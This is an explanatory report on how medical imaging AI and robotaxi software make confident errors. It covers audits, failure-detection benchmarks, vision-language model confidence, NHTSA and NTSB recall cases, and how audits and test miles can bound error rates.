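Tools for detecting brain bleeds on CT also tend to miss small ones. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that RAPID ICH, a commercial product, found 87.3% of bleeds in emergency patients, a lower share than in the tests for its US regulatory clearance. The eight bleeds it missed were all 6 mm or smaller. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 10 of the 11 missed cases were of the mildest grade. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which pools 45 studies, estimates that sensitivity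 is 7% to 8% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks. It also found that bleeds between the skull and the brain's outer membrane were the hardest to detect.

Which fractures AI tools miss in children depends on the joint and the product. In *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, three commercial tools had sensitivities of 88% to 95% on lower legs and forearms, but 73% to 92% on elbows. In *Small lesion–high risk*, one certified product found every case of one type of fracture near the top of the shin bone, but only 78% of fractures on the inner side of the ankle. A competing product had found at least 96% of both types, but with more false alarms.

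Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR, a product certified for sale in Europe, on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity ranged from 64% for partly collapsed lung tissue to 91% for fractures. They counted an abnormality only if CT confirmed it and radiologists considered it visible on the chest film. This is fair to the software, but it means that a tumour hidden behind the heart does not count as a miss. Every patient had needed a CT scan, so the results may not apply to routine chest films.

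### Missed cases without confidence scores

hChestXR gave Basar and colleagues only a yes or no for each finding, based on a threshold of 0.50. Without the underlying probabilities, they could not tell whether its misses were known unknowns or confident errors. Most of the audits above have this limitation, because they report AUROC or sensitivity for a subgroup without the confidence attached to each error. Pedersen and colleagues are a partial exception, since they compared confidence with and without drains and found MedCLIP overconfident in both groups.

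Some breast screening studies do report scores for individual missed cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers found between screening rounds, after radiologists had found nothing at screening. The software rated each earlier scan from 1 to 10. It gave 17 the top score, which could have prompted a second look. It rated 19 as low risk. In hindsight, radiologists could see no sign of cancer on 12 of those 19 scans and at least a slight sign on the other 7.

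A high AI risk score on a mammogram is weak evidence of cancer. According to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, just under 90% of mammograms in the top 5% of scores show no cancer, and calcium deposits are the most common finding in these false alarms.

Studying deference failures at screening requires cancers that the software missed and radiologists caught. Interval cancers can't be used because radiologists missed all of them at screening. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compares cancers that only radiologists caught with cancers that only the software caught. Readers who looked again rated 17% of the software's misses as very visible, compared with 26% of the radiologists' misses.

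## Whether confidence scores catch medical imaging errors

Several research benchmarks record how confident a classifier was in each error, which most clinical audits do not. These benchmarks test whether a confidence score is lower for the classifier's wrong predictions than for its right ones.

### How researchers measure failure detection

Suppose a classifier labels five films. Its labels, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong. The AUROC for errors, a common measure, is the chance that a random right label has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. The right label scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

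Another measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averages the system's error rates as it accepts more labels and defers fewer, starting with the most confident. The error rate is 0% if the system accepts one label, 50% if it accepts two, and 33%, 25% and 40% if it accepts three, four and five. The AURC is therefore about 30%. It would be 13% if the confident error had ranked fourth instead of second.

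A more accurate classifier gets a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker avoid the measure for that reason in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022). Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger use it in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) because they want to judge the classifier and the score together. A patient is equally safe whether the classifier avoids an error or the score catches it. They build on an earlier study outside medicine, in which Jaeger and others objected that researchers rarely tested the two as one system, or on data that differed from the training data.

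Both measures use only the order of the scores, so poor calibration doesn't necessarily affect them. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that ranked the same 10,000 answers identically. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for one and 0.45 for the other, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.82 for both.

### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, ranging from tissue slides to retinal photographs. The simplest score was the probability the model gave its chosen label, and none of the others, which included ensembles and distances between internal features, consistently beat it. The scores separated correct predictions from errors better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset. But on most datasets, a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions also accepted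 a very high share of the errors.

Those tests mostly used images like the ones in training. Bungert and colleagues added blur, noise and brightness changes, and kept whole hospitals, laboratory batches or variants of a disease out of training. The table gives the AURC in percent, first for the simplest score and then for the best of nine scores in each test.

| Task | No change | Altered images | New hospital or batch | New disease variants |
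|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.5 |

Even choosing the best score in hindsight lowered the AURC by less than four points in every test with changed data. The score that did best on new kinds of skin lesion did worst on new kinds of lung nodule. Bungert and colleagues concluded that no score could reliably prevent silent failures, their term for confident errors. The AURC does not show how much of the rise from 0.5% to 49.3% comes from a less accurate classifier and how much from worse ranking by the confidence score.

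A classifier confidently labeled some malignant skin lesions benign when they came from a hospital absent from its training data. Judging from the images, one cause may be that these lesions were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions it had learned from. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers also became "over-confidently wrong" on cancer slides from a new hospital.

### Later tests at new hospitals

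More recent work has not overturned these results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH films and tested them on films from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a film showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of its positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Confidence, measured as the distance from the decision threshold, separated right from wrong positive calls with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. The AUROC was higher for negative calls, where an error is a missed finding, at 0.70 to 0.84.

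Confidence scores can still help filter out some errors. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's positive calls reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%. But thresholds chosen at the NIH could fail badly elsewhere. With one such threshold, a network found 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although it ranked the Stanford films fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

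Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A doctor might distrust a prediction if the highlighted area lies outside the chest. For each positive call, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this to the confidence score. Adding it could not have raised the AUROC by more than about 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made error detection worse for one network. A confident false alarm comes from something that looks like strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

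Flagging unfamiliar images does not solve the problem either. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), networks that outline organs and tumours handled some images from unfamiliar sources well and failed on some from familiar ones. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, points out that setting a threshold for a model requires known failures from the site where it will be used. These are hard to collect when the model is good, and developers may need to collect them again after every update.

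Technology Networks reports better results for TRUECAM, which identifies cancer subtypes on pathology slides and reliably met preset accuracy targets by leaving difficult cases to pathologists. As in the hospital example, however, a system that meets its target on average can still make many confident errors in a subgroup.

### Vision-language models that state their confidence

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image and can give its confidence in words or numbers. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested in *Answer or Defer?* whether a hospital could set a threshold on that number to decide when to defer. They showed eight open models 1,206 brain scan slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Each model answered whether the slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from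 0 to 100.

On the glioma patients, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the right answers. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Gemma's average confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. It was 0.969 when Gemma correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, it was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong.

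A validation test on healthy volunteers can mislead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly labeled 84% of their slices normal, so it met a 20% error limit without deferring any, but it found only 4% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients. The task was harder than an ordinary reading because each model saw one slice at a time and changes left by treatment counted as abnormal. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), an earlier audit, found average confidence between 0.82 and 0.97 on wrong answers. The most accurate model was also the most confident in its errors.

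Other uncertainty measures work somewhat better than stated confidence might suggest, but they work worst on the least accurate models, where doctors need them most. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight measures on 12 models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The highest AUROC any measure reached was 0.72 for the most accurate model, which got 47% of the questions right, and only 0.55 for the least accurate, which got 34% right.

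They then replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely changed, so an uncertainty threshold would have given almost no warning of the errors. However, uncertainty on the original question predicted which answers would be wrong after the change. Training may also help. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that a model trained to state better-calibrated confidence made fewer wrong recommendations because it abstained when unsure.

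### Two models that missed every pneumothorax

The network in the earlier chest-drain audit did worse on untreated pneumothoraces. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) found that two models missed every pneumothorax in their test. The test had 6,048 yes/no questions about films from ChestX-ray14, balanced by age and sex. For each of seven findings, it used 432 films that showed the finding and 432 that did not.

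Five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered the questions. One, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost everything. The table shows how the other four did on pneumothorax. Radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax on the films in the second collection, so errors in labels taken from reports cannot explain the result. The table's confidence and accuracy figures are for the 864 pneumothorax questions from ChestX-ray14.

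| Model | Found, ChestX-ray14 | Found, outlined films | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 47% | 99.2% | 66.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 86% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0% | 75.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 50.0% |

HuatuoGPT and Qwen missed all 432 pneumothoraces in each collection, including the 144 largest of those radiologists had outlined, and their answers expressed no uncertainty. In one explanation, Qwen correctly described the clear space that a pneumothorax leaves between the lung and the chest wall, then wrote that the film did not show one.

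Kale and Bajwa ruled out prompt wording, reduced image resolution and the presence of other findings as explanations for Qwen's misses. Qwen never answered "yes" to a pneumothorax film under any of four prompts, much as some text models repeat the same wrong answer. It also found none in 100 films at full resolution, or in the 210 films where pneumothorax was the only labelled finding. Its 72-billion-parameter version found 19 of 432 (4%). Larger size did help MedGemma, whose 27-billion-parameter version found 57%.

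The title's warning about aggregate accuracy does not fully fit these two models, because their overall scores should already have worried anyone planning to use them. Across all seven findings, Qwen answered 52% of questions correctly and HuatuoGPT 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

A confidence threshold would have caught few of Qwen's misses. Its average confidence in "no" was 97.4% on films with a pneumothorax, which implies about 97.8% on films without one. Because Qwen always answered "no", it was wrong on exactly the films with a pneumothorax, so its score had the same AUROC for detecting errors as for detecting pneumothorax, 0.586. HuatuoGPT's was 0.641.

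### Reading the finding from the model's internal state

Kale and Bajwa then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict pneumothorax from the models' internal activity in the last layer just before the answer. On the outlined films, the probe's AUROC was 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, although both models had denied every pneumothorax. It was 0.851 for Lingshu and 0.891 for MedGemma.

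On ChestX-ray14, the probe's AUROC was only 0.545 for Qwen and 0.613 for HuatuoGPT, slightly below those of the models' own answer scores. When the positive films were limited to 92 without a visible chest drain, the probe's AUROC fell below 0.5 for both models, so the probe may have relied partly on drains. Kale and Bajwa consider the outlined films decisive because radiologists confirmed that each pneumothorax was present. But a film can show both a pneumothorax and a drain, so the outlines do not fully rule out this shortcut. Kale and Bajwa also report the answer scores only for ChestX-ray14, so it is hard to tell how much information the models lost between their internal state and their answers.

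Even so, the result is evidence that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal a confident error. Unlike a berry classifier whose features record only colour, Qwen had internal activity that differed between films with and without the finding, at least in the outlined collection. Someone who knew how to read that difference could have used it to send some of the missed cases to a doctor.

Training the probe required labelled examples of pneumothorax, the finding that the models missed. A hospital would have to suspect a problem with pneumothorax before collecting films with known answers, and it could then use those films to count the model's misses directly. The probe does not contradict the proof that inputs and confidence scores alone cannot bound the error rate, because the labels supply the missing information.

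The probe would also be weak at flagging pneumothoraces. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.716 means that a threshold that refers 20% of the clear films would catch about 49% of the pneumothoraces.

The audit covers a few open models answering yes/no questions, so it does not show how often the newest commercial models fail like this or what happens when a model writes a full report. It also does not show that missing training data caused the failure. In Qwen, the probe worked best on an early layer and got worse towards the output, but Kale and Bajwa do not establish why. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT both started from Qwen2.5-VL and then received further medical training, yet only Lingshu learned to report pneumothorax. Different training examples could explain this, but the audit did not compare them.

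## Rare situations and wrong decisions in automated driving

A robotaxi has no human driver, so its software has to decide when to involve a person. Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox both employ remote staff who respond to requests from the cars or guide them out of difficult situations, which the industry calls remote assistance. This is a form of deferral in which the remote worker is the mentor.

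Deferral is harder on the road than in a hospital, because reading an X-ray can wait. At 40 mph a car travels about 59 feet a second, so it goes nearly 300 feet while waiting five seconds for an answer. Usually the car has to slow down or stop before asking, so its software has to notice the problem early.

Most of the public evidence comes from two US agencies. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fixing a defect counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The agencies' documents can serve as case reports for examining whether the car in each incident detected the object or situation, classified it correctly, and requested help.

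### Two earlier accidents

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and other object. After each switch the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The switching was a sign of uncertainty, but it did not trigger a warning to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The first audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

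In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet.

### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the answers to the three questions for eight more recent cases. "Not reported" means the available accounts do not mention remote staff, so the car may still have contacted them.

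| Case | Detected? | Classified correctly? | Asked for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes, but misjudged what the bus needed | Not reported |
| Waymo, school bus in Austin, January 2026 | Yes | Apparently unsure | Yes, and got a wrong answer |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Waymo, closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Unclear | No | Not reported |
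| Waymo, coned-off lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Not reported |
| Waymo, police officer directing traffic, recalled November 2026 | Yes, until something blocked the view | Yes, at first | Not reported |
| Zoox, fire scene in smoke, June 2026 | Apparently not | No | Only to reverse out |
| Zoox, car edging out of a driveway, April 2025 | Yes | Mispredicted its movement | Not reported |

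### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* of a case in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 cars. It had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and drive it on to clear the path.

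The car had already detected the bus and was yielding to it, so the error came after perception. The software mispredicted the surrounding traffic, and one of its rules gave too much weight to getting out of the way. Nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that the software registered any uncertainty.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

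### A remote worker's wrong answer

Eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of January 12, in clear weather, the bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

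The mentor was wrong, so this was not a deference failure. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter would not have helped, since both are only as good as the mentor.

The car was also already doing the right thing when it asked. A system can reduce this risk by weighing the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

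0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

A 32% chance that children are boarding is far too high for the car to proceed. It should wait or ask a second person. The NTSB has not published the software's own estimate or determined why the agent answered "No".

The NTSB is also investigating other Austin cases, including one on January 14. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another on March 25. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance. In the January 12 case, investigators have published both the question to remote staff and the answer. The published accounts of the other school-bus cases do not show whether anyone consulted remote staff.

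### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to formally review whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the update.

That shows the incidents continued, but not that the update had no effect. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and about 50 weeks between then and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, two thirds would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. (School holidays and changes in the number of cars on the road would alter this comparison.)

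The early reports from Austin are also hard to interpret. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district counted 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about software updates. But Waymo only began installing the fix that day, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three incidents after the update was complete.

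The update may also have removed the cause that Waymo found but left others in place. It stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still, but it could not prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA's query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents. Waymo has responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

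### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. As Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 cars that might slow down for such water without stopping on roads with higher speed limits.

Here Waymo's car detected the danger and classified it correctly, but responded only by slowing down, which makes sense for a rough surface but not for deep water. The software had registered that the road might be impassable, and a deferral rule can act on that kind of doubt. A pessimistic agent like Cohen and Hutter's would not have driven into the water if stopping was safe.

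Better flood detection would not have solved this problem. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk. According to a later NHTSA letter, the final remedy was still under development.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's next recall involved two failures that look similar from outside the car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributes these seven events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

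A car has a basis for asking for help with a closure only if it recognises the closure. If it does but gives priority to another hazard, it has the information it needs to ask, though perhaps not the time. Waymo's explanation leaves both possibilities open for the May events, so we cannot tell how many of those cars could have asked for help.

Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven near San Francisco. Cars in a fleet run largely the same software, so if one misjudges a situation, the others probably will too. When several human drivers approach the same closed ramp, some will probably read the sign even if others miss it. A second Waymo car is much less likely to catch the first one's mistake, as is another member of an ensemble that has learned the same shortcut.

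Waymo's remedy improved how the software recognises construction zones and changed how it ranks them against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Waymo added better information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available once a car has entered a zone. Assistance at that stage can only limit the danger. Information about planned closures can prevent a car from entering even if it would not recognise a sign, but only if the closure has been announced.

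### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles without a finished software fix.

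Another incident shortly before the ban involved a rolling roadblock, in which a police car drives slowly from side to side across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Police cars and freeway shoulders are familiar objects. The software might have classified both correctly and still treated the police car as a slow vehicle to pass. Or it might have recognised the roadblock and responded badly, as in the flood case. The public accounts do not show which happened, and a video of the car's behaviour could not show it either.

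### People who disappear from view

The other November recall concerned traffic directed by hand by police officers and emergency workers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update on November 6.

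The car had therefore detected the officer and at first responded correctly. The difficulty came once the officer was out of sight, when a human driver would normally assume that the instruction to stop still applied. If software judges the intersection only by what is currently visible, it may be highly confident in its reading of the scene and still be wrong, because the officer who gave the instruction is no longer in view.

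Zoox reported a related defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare situations, a Zoox car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start to drive. Zoox argued that the risk was limited when a collision had put the person there, because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. That system does not depend on the main perception system being uncertain, so it can alert staff in some cases where perception has failed, but only after an impact.

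### Smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, which emergency workers had not yet marked off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 cars because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

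This case fits the pattern of a missed situation more closely than the others. Remote assistance worked once the car had stopped, but there is no record that the car requested it before entering. Zoox found no similar event in its records. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

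### A prediction with too much confidence

The clearest example of a confident error is an earlier Zoox crash, because the company itself identified confidence as part of the cause. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that, at speeds above 40 mph, its software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out of a driveway will continue into the lane. The robotaxi plans its path around that prediction and cannot react in time if the vehicle stops and stays still.

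An invented example shows why confidence matters here. Suppose the robotaxi can brake, for a penalty of 1, or take a path that has no penalty if the other vehicle pulls out but a penalty of 100 if it stops. Braking is better whenever the chance of the vehicle stopping is above 1%. If vehicles in this position stop 20% of the time but the software estimates 0.5%, the robotaxi always takes the dangerous path, for an average penalty of 20. An estimate of 5% would still be far too low, but it would make the robotaxi brake.

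The car needed to be uncertain enough to slow down, since there was too little time for a person to answer a request for help. Zoox at first kept its driverless cars off roads with speeds above 40 mph, then released a software update within ten days of the crash.

### Keeping cars away from situations they misjudge

In several of these cases, the company first responded by restricting where or when its cars could drive. Waymo avoided roads with a high flood risk and stopped driving on freeways, and Zoox avoided faster roads. Such restrictions resemble a novelty detector that uses maps, weather forecasts and speed limits instead of the network's own features, and they do not require the car to detect that it is in trouble.

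These restrictions reduce service and prevent many trips that would have been safe. A company also has to know which kind of situation to avoid, and these restrictions came only after an incident had revealed it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when students were arriving or leaving, but Wilson reports that Waymo declined.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

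These documents establish that certain failures happen, and often how. One well-documented event is enough to show that a car can detect deep water and still drive into it. But most explanations of the causes come from the manufacturers, who hold the logs and have an interest in how the public understands the defect. The NTSB's Austin investigation is valuable partly because the bus's own cameras recorded the event independently of Waymo.

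Those cameras are also one reason the incidents cannot be turned into a rate. A district with cameras on its buses will record more violations than one without them, even if the cars behave identically in both. Counts also depend on definitions. Austin's schools documented 19 incidents by late November 2025, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect it had found.

Crash statistics do not show how often Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure could be right even if the cars often passed stopped buses, because an illegal pass counts as a crash only if the car hits something. Estimating that rate would require the total number of stopped buses the cars met, including those for which they waited correctly.

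Of the recall reports, only Zoox's on the Las Vegas crash describes the software's confidence. The question sent from the car in Austin suggests some doubt, but a fixed rule could also have required the car to send one for every stopped school bus. Without the logs, we cannot classify most of these cases as known unknowns or confident errors.

### Tests with unfamiliar objects

Researchers can measure how often detectors fail on collections of unusual road scenes where the right answers are known. CODA, a dataset from 2022, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects in each, such as a dog crossing the street. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. Average recall is the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how accurately it must outline them.

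SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark from 2021, tests how well novelty detectors find pixels in road photos that belong to something outside the training categories. A detector that scored each pixel by the model's highest class probability flagged 72% of the ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. DenseHybrid, a 2022 method trained partly on photos with objects pasted in from other photos, reduced this to about 10%. On a separate set of photos with obstacles on the road, it reduced the false-alarm rate from about 17% to 0.2%.

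Specialised training can therefore make a large difference, at least for objects that stand out from the road. These results do not give the error rate of a robotaxi, because the researchers chose unusual scenes and the tests use single photos. Waymo's and Zoox's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car may also avoid a solid object that it cannot identify.

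The benchmarks also leave out most of the problems behind the recalls. School buses, traffic cones and police officers are all common in traffic, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would not flag them. To test for the failures in Austin or on the freeways, researchers would need scenes in which familiar objects call for an unusual response, and a record of what the car did next.

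## What audits and test miles can bound

The hospital with the 10,000 chest films could find its hidden errors by auditing a random sample of the 8,000 films the system accepted, instead of only the referred ones. If the classifier misread 675 of the 8,000, a radiologist who checks 200 of them will find about 17 errors. This doesn't require anyone to suspect the missing subgroup or trust the confidence scores. The radiologist's labels reveal errors that the inputs and confidence scores cannot. Because the films are chosen at random, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all accepted films.

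### The rule of three

A good system may make no errors in the sample, but that doesn't mean its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30, crediting the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above 5%.

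If a hospital audits 3,000 confident decisions at random and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among such decisions is 0.1%. With one error, the bound is about 4.7 divided by the number of decisions audited, or 0.16%, and with two it is 0.21%.

The bound is much weaker for subgroups. A subgroup that makes up 1% of cases contributes about 30 of the 3,000 checked, so its bound is 3/30, or 10%. Lowering that to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases from the subgroup, or about 300,000 random checks. A hospital that can recognise the subgroup can sample it directly and check only 3,000 cases. It can't do this for a subgroup that nobody has recorded, like the patients without chest drains before anyone looked for them.

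A bound on the overall error rate can fail when the mix of patients changes. If the bound is 0.1%, a classifier could meet it with a 10% error rate in a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases and no errors elsewhere. If that subgroup then grows to 20% of cases, the overall rate rises to 2%, 20 times the bound, even though the classifier has not changed.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that the checker is right. Ten films from each of 300 patients give a weaker bound than 3,000 films from different patients, because the classifier probably treats one patient's films alike. If it always does, the 3,000 films count as only 300, and the bound is 1%. If the checker notices only two thirds of the errors, a clean audit of 3,000 independent films bounds the rate at 0.15%. At five minutes a film, that audit takes a radiologist 250 hours, and a bound ten times lower takes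 ten times as long.

### How many miles a fleet has to drive

Test driving can work like an audit in which each mile is a trial. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

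Injuries and crashes are more common, so they take fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
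| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

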